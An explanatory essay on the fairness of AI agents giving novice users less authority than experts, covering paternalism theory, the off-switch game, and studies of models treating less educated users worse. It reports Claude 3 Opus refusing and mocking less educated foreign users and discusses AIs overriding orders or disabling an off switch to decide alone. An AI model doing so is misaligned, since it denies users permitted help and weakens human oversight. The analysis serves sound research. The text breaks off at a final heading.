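# Fairness of giving novice users less authority over AI than expert users

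## What does it mean for an AI to give one user less authority than another?

Some AI systems book, buy, file and invest on people's behalf. Such a system will sometimes receive an instruction that looks like a mistake. If the user's knowledge affects whether the system carries it out, experts (people with much knowledge and skill in the matter at hand) will have more say over what the system does for them than novices, who have little of either. The reason for treating them differently is that novices are wrong more often. Whether this is fair to novices is a harder question, and it draws on an older argument about paternalism, which is interference with someone's choice, without consent, for that person's own good.

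Suppose an actuary, who calculates financial risk for a living, and a cleaner have the same amount saved and use the same AI to manage it. Each tells the AI to put everything into one company's shares, which is risky because a single company can fail. The AI buys the shares for the actuary but refuses to buy them for the cleaner, on the grounds that he probably does not know what he is doing and would be better off without them.

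Writers on AI design already debate such refusals. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes holding conversational agents, or the companies behind them, to the standard of a fiduciary, someone who, like a trustee, must act in a client's interest. It considers the objection that such an agent would refuse to advise a user on the best vape because vaping is bad for them. *Positive Alignment* (2026), on AI that supports human flourishing, leaves open when a system may "constrain, redirect or resist" what a user wants for the user's longer-term good. The savings case is more complicated because the AI resists one user and obeys another who wants the same thing.

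### Authority and its lookalikes

A person has authority over his own affairs when his decision settles what happens in a matter that mainly concerns himself. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, illustrates this with two hospital patients who need a feeding tube and refuse the surgery. Bob understands the risks and benefits and thinks the operation is not worth it, so his doctor must not operate, even if she is sure that it would do him good. Carl is confused, holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and cannot make the decision competently. The person who decides for him still decides against the tube, because Carl's strong wish to avoid surgery outweighs everything else that bears on his good. Both men avoid surgery because they want to, but only Bob has authority, since his refusal excludes the other considerations, while Carl's is weighed against them and happens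 to be the strongest. Groll calls Bob's will "structurally decisive" and Carl's "substantially decisive".

If an AI obeys an actuary only because actuaries' instructions usually turn out well, it is judging her order by its likely results, and she will lose her say as soon as that estimate changes. The AI defers to her only if it would act on her decision even where it would have chosen otherwise. Seeing it obey one order is not enough to tell whether it is deferring to her or acting on its own estimate.

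Groll also gives a reason to keep expertise and authority apart. An actuary's claim that a share is safe is a reason to believe it only to the extent that her claims are reliable, and good evidence to the contrary removes that reason. Bob's refusal is a demand rather than a claim, so his doctor can be certain that it will do him no good and still have reason to comply, because the decision is Bob's to make. The actuary's training makes her a better source on risk than the cleaner, but it doesn't obviously give her more authority over her own savings than he has over his.

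Giving a user less authority is easy to confuse with other kinds of unequal treatment. The AI might give the actuary a table of volatilities and tell the cleaner, in plain words, that shares like these can lose half their value in a bad month. If the cleaner has the facts he needs and both users make their own decisions, the simpler explanation has not reduced his authority. The AI can also advise him, even unasked, without reducing it. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic attack on paternalism, allows other people to press considerations and exhortations on a man so long as "he, himself, is the final judge". Authority also doesn't depend on results. If the AI follows the actuary's decision but refuses to follow the cleaner's, the cleaner has less authority even if he ends up richer.

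A person can also have the final say but little authority. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that being able to accept or reject what an AI has produced does not give a user control over the action it carries out. If the cleaner asks for a specific purchase and the AI instead offers him three cautious portfolios, he makes the final choice, but he cannot choose the purchase he asked for.

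### Ways of reducing authority

An AI can respond to the cleaner's order in ways that run from the harmless to the drastic.

| What the AI does | What becomes of the order | The cleaner's authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warns him that one company can fail | It buys when he confirms | Intact |
| Makes him wait a week | It buys later, if he still wants the shares | Burdened |
| Demands his reasons | It buys once he has given them | Burdened, but removed if the reasons must satisfy the AI |
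| Withholds information | He decides on the facts that the AI has let him see | Partly removed, without his knowledge |
| Refuses | His savings stay where they are | Removed |
| Acts against the instruction | His savings go somewhere he did not choose | Removed, with the AI's decision in its place |

Warning a user does not reduce the user's authority. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* does not count truth-in-advertising laws as paternalistic, because they only supply information that rational people want before they decide. Mill thought the same of a warning label on a bottle of poison, since the buyer cannot want to be ignorant of what is in it.

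Delays and demands for reasons burden a user's authority, and they can remove it if the user also needs the AI's approval. Dworkin thought it reasonable for people to agree to an enforced waiting period before a step as irreversible as suicide. He also imagined a board that would have to meet the person concerned, though the person would not need its approval. If the AI asks the cleaner why he wants the shares, records the answer and buys them, he has lost some time. If it buys them only when it finds his answer good enough, he needs its permission.

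*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) proposes something gentler than refusal for AI that handles brain data. The system warns the user or suggests something less invasive, and proceeds if the user "demonstrates genuine understanding". This is a small burden for a user who passes. But something has to judge whether the user understands, and a cleaner who fails the test is no better off than if the system had simply refused, while an actuary may never have to take it. The same requirement can also burden some users more than others. Mill observed of taxes on drink that every price increase is a prohibition for people who cannot afford it, and a long questionnaire is similarly harder on somebody who gets home from work at midnight. A week's wait can make an order pointless if the price has moved by then.

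Withholding information is harder to rank. The AI doesn't block the cleaner's order, but it fails to mention, say, that he can hold single shares at all. Dworkin, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to have, as clear cases of interference. *Internal and External Paternalism* likewise counts interference with someone's decision-making alongside limits on his liberty. Concealment leaves the cleaner with a decision of sorts, but in one respect it is worse than refusal, because he can't dispute a fact he has never heard or take his money elsewhere over it, as he could with a refusal.

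A refusal matters more when the user has no other easy way to carry out his decision. If the cleaner can withdraw his savings in a minute and buy the shares through a broker, he loses the AI's help and some convenience. If the AI controls the only account, or every assistant on the market applies the same rule, he loses the power to make the decision. Acting against his instruction is more serious than refusing it, because a refusal leaves the money where he last put it, while an AI that moves it into a broad fund uses his property to carry out a plan he never adopted. In both cases the AI overrides the user, meaning that it blocks his decision or acts against it in a matter he asked it to handle.

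### When is a refusal paternalistic?

In his encyclopedia entry Dworkin gives three conditions for one party's acting paternalistically towards another:

1. The act, or the failure to act, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The interference happens without that person's consent.
3. The party interferes only because it believes that this will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote his interests, values or good.

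Dworkin finds interference the hardest of these conditions to pin down. He describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves her share of the inheritance to a sibling to use on her behalf. She had no claim to the money, so it is hard to say what the father interfered with. But the cleaner already owns his savings, so refusing to invest them as he asks, rather than merely warning him, counts as interference, at least when he has no quick way around the AI.

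Consent can be missing even when nobody acts against a person's wishes. Groll imagines a woman who secretly pays off a friend's debts; the friend has no view on this because the possibility never occurred to him. An AI that moved the cleaner's savings into safer funds overnight would be in the same position as the woman. Real consent changes the case. In Dworkin's example, Odysseus orders his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to free him. If the cleaner had told the AI at the start never to let him hold more than a fifth of his savings in one company, the AI would be enforcing his own decision when it refused. A clause deep in the terms of service is a much weaker substitute for such an instruction, especially if the actuary signed the same one and the AI never enforces it against her.

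A company that wanted to deny being paternalistic would dispute the condition about motive. It might say it refused the cleaner because it feared a lawsuit, or because he may need public support if he loses his savings. A Rhode Island court used the second kind of argument when it defended motorcycle helmet laws partly on the grounds that injured riders might become public charges, and Dworkin thought this reasoning very dubious. The argument has a further weakness in the savings case, because an actuary who loses everything may need support too. Under a rival account by Seana Shiffrin, which Groll quotes, the company could be paternalistic even if it wasn't acting for the cleaner's good, because it can be enough that it claims to know better about something that is his to decide. In the case as described, though, the AI refuses the cleaner for his own good, and all three of Dworkin's conditions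 hold.

Whether the refusal is wrong depends largely on whether the paternalism is soft, interfering only with choices that are not fully voluntary, or hard, interfering with voluntary ones too. Voigt's *Paternalism and equality* gives the example of hiding a friend's cigarettes. This may be soft paternalism if the friend has repeatedly complained that she cannot quit, but it is hard if her choice to smoke is fully voluntary. Mill's example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. If he knows of the danger and might not fall, Mill would leave the choice to him.

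The cleaner may believe that a share can never fall below the price he paid for it, in which case holding the order while the AI corrects him is soft paternalism. Or he may know that he could lose everything, and prefer a small chance of owning a house to a modest but certain pension. Continuing to refuse him is then hard paternalism. It overrides his ends as well as his means, which on Dworkin's account takes a stronger justification than correcting a mistake of fact. The AI in the example went by his occupation without finding out which was true. A soft paternalist would want to know his state of mind when he gave the order, and would have the same reason to check on an actuary who gave hers while drunk.

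Some cases fall in between. Dworkin describes smokers who know the statistics but discount the danger because it is remote, and a cleaner might likewise recite the risk of ruin without fully taking it in. Dworkin allowed some intervention in such cases if the danger is severe, but admitted that he could not say in advance which cases would qualify. If every discounted danger made a choice involuntary, soft paternalism could justify interfering with almost any risky choice. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (Sheintul, 2022) avoids this difficulty by defining hard paternalism as paternalism between competent adults. Voluntariness suits the savings case better because it concerns the particular order, whereas a judgement about the man's general abilities would not account for the actuary's bottle of wine.

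### Harm to other people

So far, only the person who gives the order has borne the loss. Mill conceded that a man's ruin also hurts those around him, and he held that society may step in when the man breaches a definite duty to someone else, though because of the breach and not the imprudence. If part of the cleaner's savings is money he holds for his daughter, the AI has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on his own good, and it has the same reason if the actuary is holding money for her daughter.

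Access programmes for professionals restrict novices to protect other people. A developer that lets only vetted specialists use an AI capable of breaking into computer systems is protecting the people whose systems a user might attack. The motive is not the novices' own good, as Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires, so the objections to paternalism do not apply. The developer must instead defend the restriction by showing how likely and how grave the harm to strangers is, and whether vetting keeps dangerous users out. Skill may even be a reason to restrict a user, since a competent attacker does more damage than a clumsy one.

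Mill's rules for selling poison distinguish protecting the buyer from protecting others. The label on the bottle protects the buyer, and the seller records the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose in a register to protect anyone the buyer might want to murder. Mill also warned that almost any freedom can be represented as making some crime easier, so a company that said it refused the cleaner to protect others would have to say who they were. Customers who would lose money by their own choice do not count as others in this sense. Dworkin classes a ban on making cigarettes as paternalism, though of an "impure" kind, because the harm requires the smoker's cooperation.

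### Novices at what?

The actuary is an expert on risk but may be a novice about bleach. If she asked an AI how to clear a blocked drain and proposed mixing two cleaning products, the AI would have reason to take the cleaner's word over hers. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) treats autonomy as partly specific to a domain: a person can govern their own actions well in one field, with informed judgement and values that are really theirs, and poorly in another. A person's expertise may also fade as they use an assistant. The paper reports a study of financial professionals who said that their knowledge of customers and financial data had declined as they relied more on AI.

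Even the savings decision draws on more than one kind of knowledge. The actuary knows more about how share prices behave, but the cleaner knows more than she or the AI does about his own life, including when he will need the money, who depends on him, and how badly he would take a loss. Mill thought that the most ordinary people have far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else has.

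People who accept all these distinctions can still disagree about the cleaner. Those who care most about autonomy will say that he should decide, even if he decides badly, because the life is his. Those who care more about protecting him will favour the refusal, because losing everything is a real harm and a cleaner probably has less to fall back on than an actuary. Others worry about bias of class and credential. The AI can't observe competence directly, so it has to infer it from a job title, a way of writing or perhaps a degree, and these may wrongly mark him as a poor judge. The remaining dispute is whether competence above some minimum should affect authority at all. The AI needs to know that a user is an actuary only if authority continues to rise with ability above that minimum.

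## Why would an AI that wants to help defer more to experts?

The most precise reason for treating the actuary and the cleaner differently comes from research on how to build a machine that lets people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine whose only goal is to do what is best for a person. Whether the machine would let her switch it off depends partly on how well she can tell when she should.

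### The off-switch game

The AI has a plan, for instance to move a user's savings into a bond fund. The plan is worth some amount U to her, above zero if it would leave her better off and below zero if it would leave her worse off. She knows U, while the AI has only a set of probabilities for the values that U might take. The AI moves first and has three options:

1. It carries out the plan without asking her, perhaps by disabling the switch, and she gets U.
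2. It tells her the plan and waits. She gets U if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.
3. It switches itself off, and she gets 0.

The AI's incentive to wait, written Δ, is the value of the second option minus the value of the better of the other two:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows a plan worth U to her, and E is the average weighted by the AI's probabilities. If Δ is above zero, the AI does better by letting her decide.

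Suppose first that she is perfectly rational, so she allows every plan that would do her good and stops every plan that would harm her. The paper's first theorem is that Δ is then never negative, and is positive whenever the AI thinks the plan has some chance of being good and some chance of being bad. Even an AI that is 99 per cent sure its plan is good does better by deferring, because she will stop the plan in the one per cent of cases where it would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

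The AI waits for the user because her choice carries information about U that it lacks. If the switch were triggered at random, waiting would be worth a weighted average of the plan's expected value and zero, the value of switching off, so the AI would do at least as well by choosing the better option itself. An AI that already knew U exactly would also gain nothing by waiting, and would do worse if she ever chose wrongly.

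Real people do choose wrongly, and the paper represents this with an error parameter β:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

When β is zero she never errs. As β grows her choices come closer to coin tosses, and in between she errs mostly when little is at stake. For a plan worth either +1 or −1, a β of about 0.46 means that she is wrong one time in ten, and a β of about 1.18 that she is wrong three times in ten. If the AI's probabilities for U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive becomes

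Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where π′ measures how strongly her choice responds to the plan's real value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she reverses what the AI would have done by itself. The first term is what the AI gains from her corrections, and it grows with the AI's uncertainty. The second is what it would lose if those corrections came at random. So the AI stops waiting for her if it becomes sure enough of its plan or if she is unreliable enough.

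In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. What the car should do is clear, and the toddler could hardly understand or respond to a fault in its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. The paper adds that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, since the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning.

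Almost everyone accepts this verdict about the toddler. But β is continuous, and the formula sets no threshold at which a person becomes competent enough to be left in charge. The cleaner and the actuary differ from the toddler only in degree. The game therefore leads to a sliding view of authority, in which a person's say rises and falls with competence and there is no level of competence above which everyone has an equal say.

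The formula may even underestimate how often novices err on important decisions. Under the formula, a user who errs 30% of the time on a plan worth ±1 would, with the same β, err only about 7% of the time if the stakes were three times as high. That is plausible for someone choosing between two lunches, but less so for someone choosing a pension, since the largest decision may also be the least familiar. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) call the assumptions about bell curves and errors unrealistic in most settings, and derive a version that needs neither.

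### What an AI gains by disobeying

In the off-switch game a user can only approve or stop what the AI proposes, whereas the cleaner gives an order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a machine a series of orders. She knows how much she cares about each feature of an outcome. The machine does not, but it can learn this from her orders. One kind of machine does whatever she orders. Another estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and takes the action that best satisfies those preferences, even if she has just ordered something else. The paper calls the average benefit of the second kind over the first the "autonomy advantage".

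A machine can do better than the orders it receives only by sometimes disobeying them. The paper proves that the best possible machine always obeys if and only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. With anyone else, as the machine learns her preferences, it ends up following her orders only when they are the best ones.

The eventual advantage is also larger for people who choose worse, so an AI that is trying to help has most to gain by overriding the people who make the most mistakes. That is the basic argument for deferring more to experts. But a person who often orders the wrong thing also gives poorer evidence of what she wants, so the AI needs longer to learn it. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the advantage rose more slowly for less rational people. A helpful AI may therefore have little to gain from overriding a novice it has only just met.

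These results assume that the machine has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues examine what happens when it does not, and two of their findings are relevant to the cleaner. The first is that the machine that would be best with a perfect model changes its behaviour if it misjudges how rational the person is. A simpler machine, which adopts whatever preferences best explain the orders, acts the same way whatever level of error it assumes. At least for the kind of error in the paper's model, then, an AI can learn from a user's orders without first rating the user as an expert or a novice, though it will still override some orders.

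The second finding is that a machine that leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that obeys blindly. Suppose the AI scores the cleaner's options by their average return and by how much they swing in value, and counts swings only against them. One company's shares swing more than a broad fund and have no better average return, so no preferences the scoring allows for could make his order right, and the AI will never follow it. If the scoring also included his chance of being able to buy a house in five years, the same order might be sensible, and the apparent novice error would have come from the AI's incomplete scoring.

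Adding irrelevant features does much less damage, since the machine becomes more obedient and still outperforms blind obedience. The paper also tests a safeguard in which the machine obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks how many its model could explain. If too few fit, the model is probably missing something, and the machine keeps obeying. The paper recommends aiming for machines that decide intelligently when to obey, but erring on the side of obedience until their models of people are better.

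### One AI and two users

A simpler calculation shows when this reasoning favours an expert. Say that the AI's plan is good for the user (+1) with probability p and bad (−1) otherwise, that stopping the plan gives 0, and that the user misjudges the plan with probability e. If the AI acts alone, the expected result is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If it defers, good plans go ahead with probability p(1 − e) and bad ones with probability (1 − p)e, so the expected result is p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e, which comes to p − e. Deferring is better than acting alone when p − e is greater than 2p − 1, and therefore when e is below 1 − p. Since 1 − p is how often the AI's plan is bad, the AI defers only to users who are wrong less often than it is. (If p were below one half, the AI would do better to drop its plan than to act on it, and it would defer only if e were below p.)

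Let the actuary misjudge one plan in ten and the cleaner three in ten.

| Probability that the AI's plan is good | Acting alone | Deferring to the actuary (e = 0.1) | Deferring to the cleaner (e = 0.3) | Whom the AI defers to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Both |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | The actuary only |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.65 | Neither |

The actuary has more authority than the cleaner only while p is between 0.7 and 0.9. The AI needs help from both of them below that range and from neither above it. At 0.8, the actuary could defend this arrangement by saying that she knows what she is doing and the cleaner does not, but at 0.95 the same reasoning favors the AI over her. The argument supports deferring to experts only until the AI has more expertise than they do, which matters to anyone who accepts it out of respect for expertise.

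The stakes matter as well as the error rates. The more general formula that Wängberg and colleagues derive allows gains and losses of different sizes. Compared with letting the AI act alone, a user's veto loses the benefit of the good plans he wrongly stops and avoids the harm of the bad plans he rightly stops. At p = 0.8, the cleaner's veto loses 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 in benefit and avoids 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 in harm, so the AI keeps the decision. If a bad plan did twice as much harm as a good plan did good, the veto would avoid 0.28 in harm and the AI would defer to him too. Approving a bad plan doesn't count against him, because the AI acting alone would have carried it out anyway, so under this calculation a novice's trusting the AI too readily is no reason to take away his veto.

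Even when the AI lets the actuary decide, she may not have authority in the sense that matters here. Suppose the AI thinks the plan has an 80 per cent chance of being good (p = 0.8), and she says no. By Bayes' rule, her refusal lowers that chance to about 31 per cent, so the AI now agrees with her and stops. A refusal from the cleaner would lower it only to about 63 per cent, and the AI would still want to go ahead. The AI treats each answer only as evidence and never acts on a decision it still thinks is mistaken, so even the actuary is in the position of Groll's patient Carl rather than Bob.

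### Raz's service conception of authority

Legal philosophy has its own theory on which authority depends on who judges better. Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asked what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority has to serve the people who are under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds three conditions in it:

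- The subject acts better on the reasons that already apply to him if he follows the authority's directives than if he doesn't.
- In the matter concerned, acting on those reasons correctly is more important than deciding for oneself.
- The authority bases its directives on an attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the subject.

Raz calls the first of these the normal justification thesis and the second the independence condition. Unlike mere advice, a directive that meets all the conditions gives the subject both a reason to follow it and a further reason not to act on considerations against it.

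If an AI were the authority, the first condition would give almost the same result as the table. At p = 0.8, the cleaner will do better by following the AI than by relying on his own judgement, but the actuary will not. Raz also intended authority to vary from person to person and subject to subject. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) recounts Raz's example of a pharmacologist who knows so much about drugs that she has no reason to defer to the law about which ones are safe. She should judge for herself whether to use an illegal drug for a rare illness, but the law still binds her on other subjects. By the same reasoning, the actuary would be exempt from the AI's directives about shares but would have to follow its directives about drain cleaner.

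The third condition limits what an AI could count as a reason. A refusal meant to protect the company from lawsuits would fail, because the company's legal exposure is not one of the cleaner's own reasons. A refusal based on what a typical saver wants would also fail if the AI didn't try to find out what this saver wants.

Quigley thinks Raz's exemption for experts is too coarse, because people with no general expertise can sometimes see that an authority has made a mistake. In one of his examples, a government has reasonably banned travel between districts during a pandemic, and a woman's sick relative lives a few streets away, across a district boundary. She knows nothing special about epidemics, but she knows that the boundary had to be drawn somewhere and that her relative needs help. Quigley calls this "accidental expertise". The cleaner may have some too. If the AI proposes putting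 his savings in a bond that he can't sell for five years, and his landlord has just told him to move out by spring, he has better grounds for judging that plan than an AI that doesn't know about the move. A rule that the AI should defer only to experts in finance would not cover him.

One could defend Raz by arguing that people who look for exceptions will find them out of bias, and do worse than if they had simply obeyed. Quigley answers that a person can allow for bias and still use her judgement, for instance by going against the authority only when she is at least 75 per cent sure, rather than 51. Instead of treating deference as binding, he would have people obey by habit but stop to reflect when something looks suspicious. This suits the cleaner's case better than an exemption based on his occupation, because he can notice an error about his own circumstances without being able to run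 the AI's calculations.

### Does judging better give the right to decide?

The table shows which policy has the best expected results. It does not establish who may decide unless we also assume that whoever would get the better result in a matter is entitled to settle it. But being right more often does not obviously give one person authority over another, and the same assumption would let any sufficiently superior mind run the actuary's affairs.

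Raz's theory comes closest to supplying the premise but falls short in two ways, one of which is the independence condition. Kirby explains that the condition's chief purpose is to protect people's autonomy, by which Raz means their part in making their own lives through the projects, commitments and relationships they choose. Autonomy sometimes gives a person a reason to decide for himself even though he would choose better by obeying someone else. For example, a man could have good reason to choose his own wife even if he expected to choose somewhat worse than a matchmaker with an excellent record.

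People could dispute how much of the savings case this covers. Choosing whether to spend the next ten years saving for a house or a comfortable retirement looks like part of making a life. Choosing between two funds with the same risk and slightly different charges does not, and the cleaner may lose nothing he values if the AI makes that choice. The order to buy one company's shares falls in between. A defender of the refusal could add that, for Raz, an autonomous choice has to be informed, and that the cleaner's might not be, but this is a reason to inform him first. Once he knows the risks, deciding for himself has as much value for him as for the actuary, even if she would still choose better.

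Raz's account also depends on the subject's own judgement. He argued that a person who follows an authority remains self-reliant, because he uses his own judgement to recognise the authority, much as he does when deciding to take advice or use a technical device. Raz therefore held that an authority's legitimacy must be "knowable to its subjects". A cleaner who looked into an AI's record and decided to follow it on investments would meet this condition. One whose AI quietly refused his order, or moved his money overnight, would not, since nobody asked for his judgement. The normal justification thesis may imply that he would be wise to follow the AI, but it does not justify letting the AI act without him. Kirby finds Raz inconsistent here, because the argument about self-reliance requires people to recognise an authority as legitimate, while his account of how government may promote good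 lives seems to allow authority over people who do not.

Other critics think reliability is the wrong foundation for authority. According to the *Minnesota Law Review*'s introduction to Raz's article, they hold that legitimate authority, or at least legitimate political authority, requires a special connection between the rulers and the ruled, which the service conception overlooks. Consent or membership of a community might create that connection. Raz gave consent only a marginal role, so in his view the cleaner's signature on the terms of service could do little to create authority that the other conditions had not already justified. His critics would ask what connects the AI to the cleaner besides a good record. The most obvious connection is that it works for him, which sounds more like a reason for it to take his instructions than for him to take its.

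### Knowing the means and knowing one's aims

A defender of the AI can argue, without claiming any right, that a helpful assistant does whatever leaves the user best off. This defence requires the AI to know what "best off" means for this user, and the cleaner is not a novice on that question.

The value of a plan depends on what will happen if the AI carries it out, and on how much the user wants that to happen. The actuary will predict the outcome better than the cleaner, but neither she nor the AI can easily match his knowledge of his own aims. Research on off switches assumes this difference between the human and the AI. Wängberg and colleagues say that the AI may reason better and process data faster but knows less about what the human values, which the human "knows by definition". That is too strong for real people, who can be mistaken about how they will feel after losing everything,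 but the AI has reason to defer to the cleaner about his aims as long as he knows them better than it does.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the example of an AI that learns a person's taste in risotto from a list of comparisons between recipes with more butter and less. She might be a bad cook, but the AI is still trying to find out what she likes. The paper proves that an AI with no uncertainty about a person's preferences never defers to her if she sometimes makes mistakes, while an uncertain AI may. In 1,000 simulations, an AI that kept only its single best estimate of her preferences never deferred, but versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

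Uncertainty about what the user wants can have a large effect in the savings case. Suppose that 95 per cent of the AI's financial plans achieve their aim. If it also knew for certain what the cleaner wanted, p would be 0.95 and it would defer to neither user. Now suppose that it is only 70 per cent sure that he wants a secure pension rather than a chance at a house, and that a plan with the wrong aim is a bad plan. Then p falls to 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, and acting alone is worth 0.33. Deferring to the cleaner is worth 0.365, even if he still misjudges three plans in ten. If he always recognises a plan with the wrong aim, and errs three times in ten only about the financial side, deferring to him is worth about 0.46. The AI now has reason to let the novice decide, even though it is as good at finance as before.

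A designer can't simply increase the AI's uncertainty until every user is safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI becomes less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that the loss is greater when it has more options to choose from. The uncertainty has to be justified, and with a stranger's savings it often will be, because an account balance doesn't show what the money is for.

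However, the AI could ask him what he wants and then choose the investments itself. If his answer settles the aim, acting alone is again worth 0.90, nearly twice as much as deferring to him on the whole plan. He would then have authority over the aim but not the means, and at that level of skill so would the actuary. This division is sensible for some decisions. Few drivers object when anti-lock brakes override their pressure on the pedal, because they want the car to stop and don't mind how the brakes do it.

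The protection also weakens as the AI learns. If the cleaner has authority only because he knows something the AI does not, he loses that authority once the AI learns it too. The machine in *Should Robots be Obedient?* becomes less obedient as it becomes more certain of the person's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if an AI can learn about someone's aims from other sources, it may have reason to disable the switch, collect the information and then decide alone. An AI that had read ten years of the cleaner's messages might predict his answer well enough to stop asking.

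Two things limit that conclusion. First, means and aims are often hard to separate. The same order to put everything into one company could be a poor way to save for a pension or a reasonable way to pursue a small chance of a house. An AI that assumes the cleaner is cautious will read it as a mistake about means. Second, some aims do not exist until the person decides. If the cleaner has not yet chosen between the house and the pension, his messages contain no settled preference for the AI to discover, and a forecast of what he would choose is not yet his choice. Raz's independence condition matters most for decisions of this kind, and the AI's superiority in finance has no bearing on them.

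## Do today's AI systems treat less expert users differently?

The AI in the off-switch game works out whether the user's judgement is better than its own. A chatbot could treat the actuary and the cleaner differently without doing this. It could have learned to do so from its training text, or from the people who rated its answers during training. Researchers test for different treatment by asking a chatbot the same question with different descriptions of the user and comparing the replies.

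Most of the evidence is about how models answer questions, rather than how they respond to instructions. The experiments below measure whether a model gets a question right, what it leaves out, whether it refuses to answer, and how readily it accepts what people tell it. None of them involves a model that controls someone's savings and is instructed to buy shares. Only omissions and refusals bear directly on authority, since a wrong answer can harm the cleaner without taking a decision away from him.

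### Wrong answers and refusals

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. The test used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. One biography describes a Harvard-trained neuroscientist. Another describes Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'", and a third describes Alexei, who mends old cars in a Russian village and speaks imperfect English. On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse for less educated users, and for non-native speakers, than they did with no biography.

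Jimmy differs from the neuroscientist in much more than schooling. The researchers therefore also wrote two pairs of biographies, one American and one Iranian. Within each pair the wording was very similar and the hobbies were identical, and only the education differed. These are the percentages of questions that two of the models answered correctly:

| Biography | Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | GPT-4, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, SciQ |
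| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.2 | 95.6 | 81.0 | 96.2 |
| American, highly educated | 76.5 | 94.1 | 79.9 | 95.4 |
| American, less educated | 74.1 | 91.7 | 79.1 | 96.2 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 77.4 | 94.8 | 80.4 | 96.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 66.2 | 69.3 | 80.2 | 95.4 |

GPT-4's scores barely changed. Claude's fell by about four percentage points on each test for the less educated American, and by 12 and 26 points for the less educated Iranian. A lower score need not reflect a judgement about the user. Llama 3's science score fell from 89 per cent to 67 for the highly educated American, but only to 74 for the less educated one, so any irrelevant text in front of the question may have been enough to lower its score.

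Some of Claude's drop in accuracy may be due to refusals, because a question it declined did not count as correct. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9 per cent of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61 per cent when there was no biography. The rate was 3.01 per cent for less educated Americans and 3.77 per cent for highly educated foreigners, so neither little schooling nor foreign origin alone raised it much. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated foreigners no more often than they refused users without a biography.

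The study's refusals bear most directly on authority, because Claude withheld answers from these users that it gave to other people. One science question was about which type of bomb releases more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. When given no user biography, Claude correctly answered nuclear. It told the less educated Russian that it was not comfortable discussing explosives, and suggested talking about fishing instead. In another case it declined because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74 per cent of its refusals to less educated users. The figure was below 1 per cent for highly educated users and for the other two models.

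When asked how to invest so as to be sure of beating inflation, Claude answered in one of these replies, in broken English, that people in its village did not worry about such complicated matters. The model seems to have been writing as if it were the villager who asked, instead of writing to him. That is a different fault from deciding that he could not handle the facts, though both leave him without an answer.

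Claude's treatment of people also did not follow their expertise very closely. A further experiment used adapted biographies of real doctoral students, all with the same level of education. Claude scored 82 per cent on TruthfulQA for a Chinese man, 81 for an American man and 76 for an Iranian man. If Claude was estimating competence at all, it was using things that have little to do with competence.

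Newer models have replaced all three, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot as Jimmy did. Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that their machine-written biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. They defend the method by noting that memory features carry details about a user from one conversation to the next. They also suggest two causes that could persist in newer models. People who rate answers during training may reward answers that confirm their own beliefs, so that a model learns to give worse answers to users who seem less educated. Training a model not to mislead people may also teach it to withhold answers from users it seems likely to mislead.

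More recent work on fluency uses real requests instead of invented biographies. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) took people's requests for writing help, produced 190,911 versions at different levels of English, and compared the responses of 34 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). The models did not copy misspellings, but they did mirror the vocabulary and rhetoric of the request, and the least fluent requests got substantially worse responses than the most fluent ones. A model may mirror a user's weak writing without judging him incompetent, but the effect is much the same for a cleaner who asks for help with a formal letter to his landlord because he finds formal writing hard.

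### Health advice from newer models

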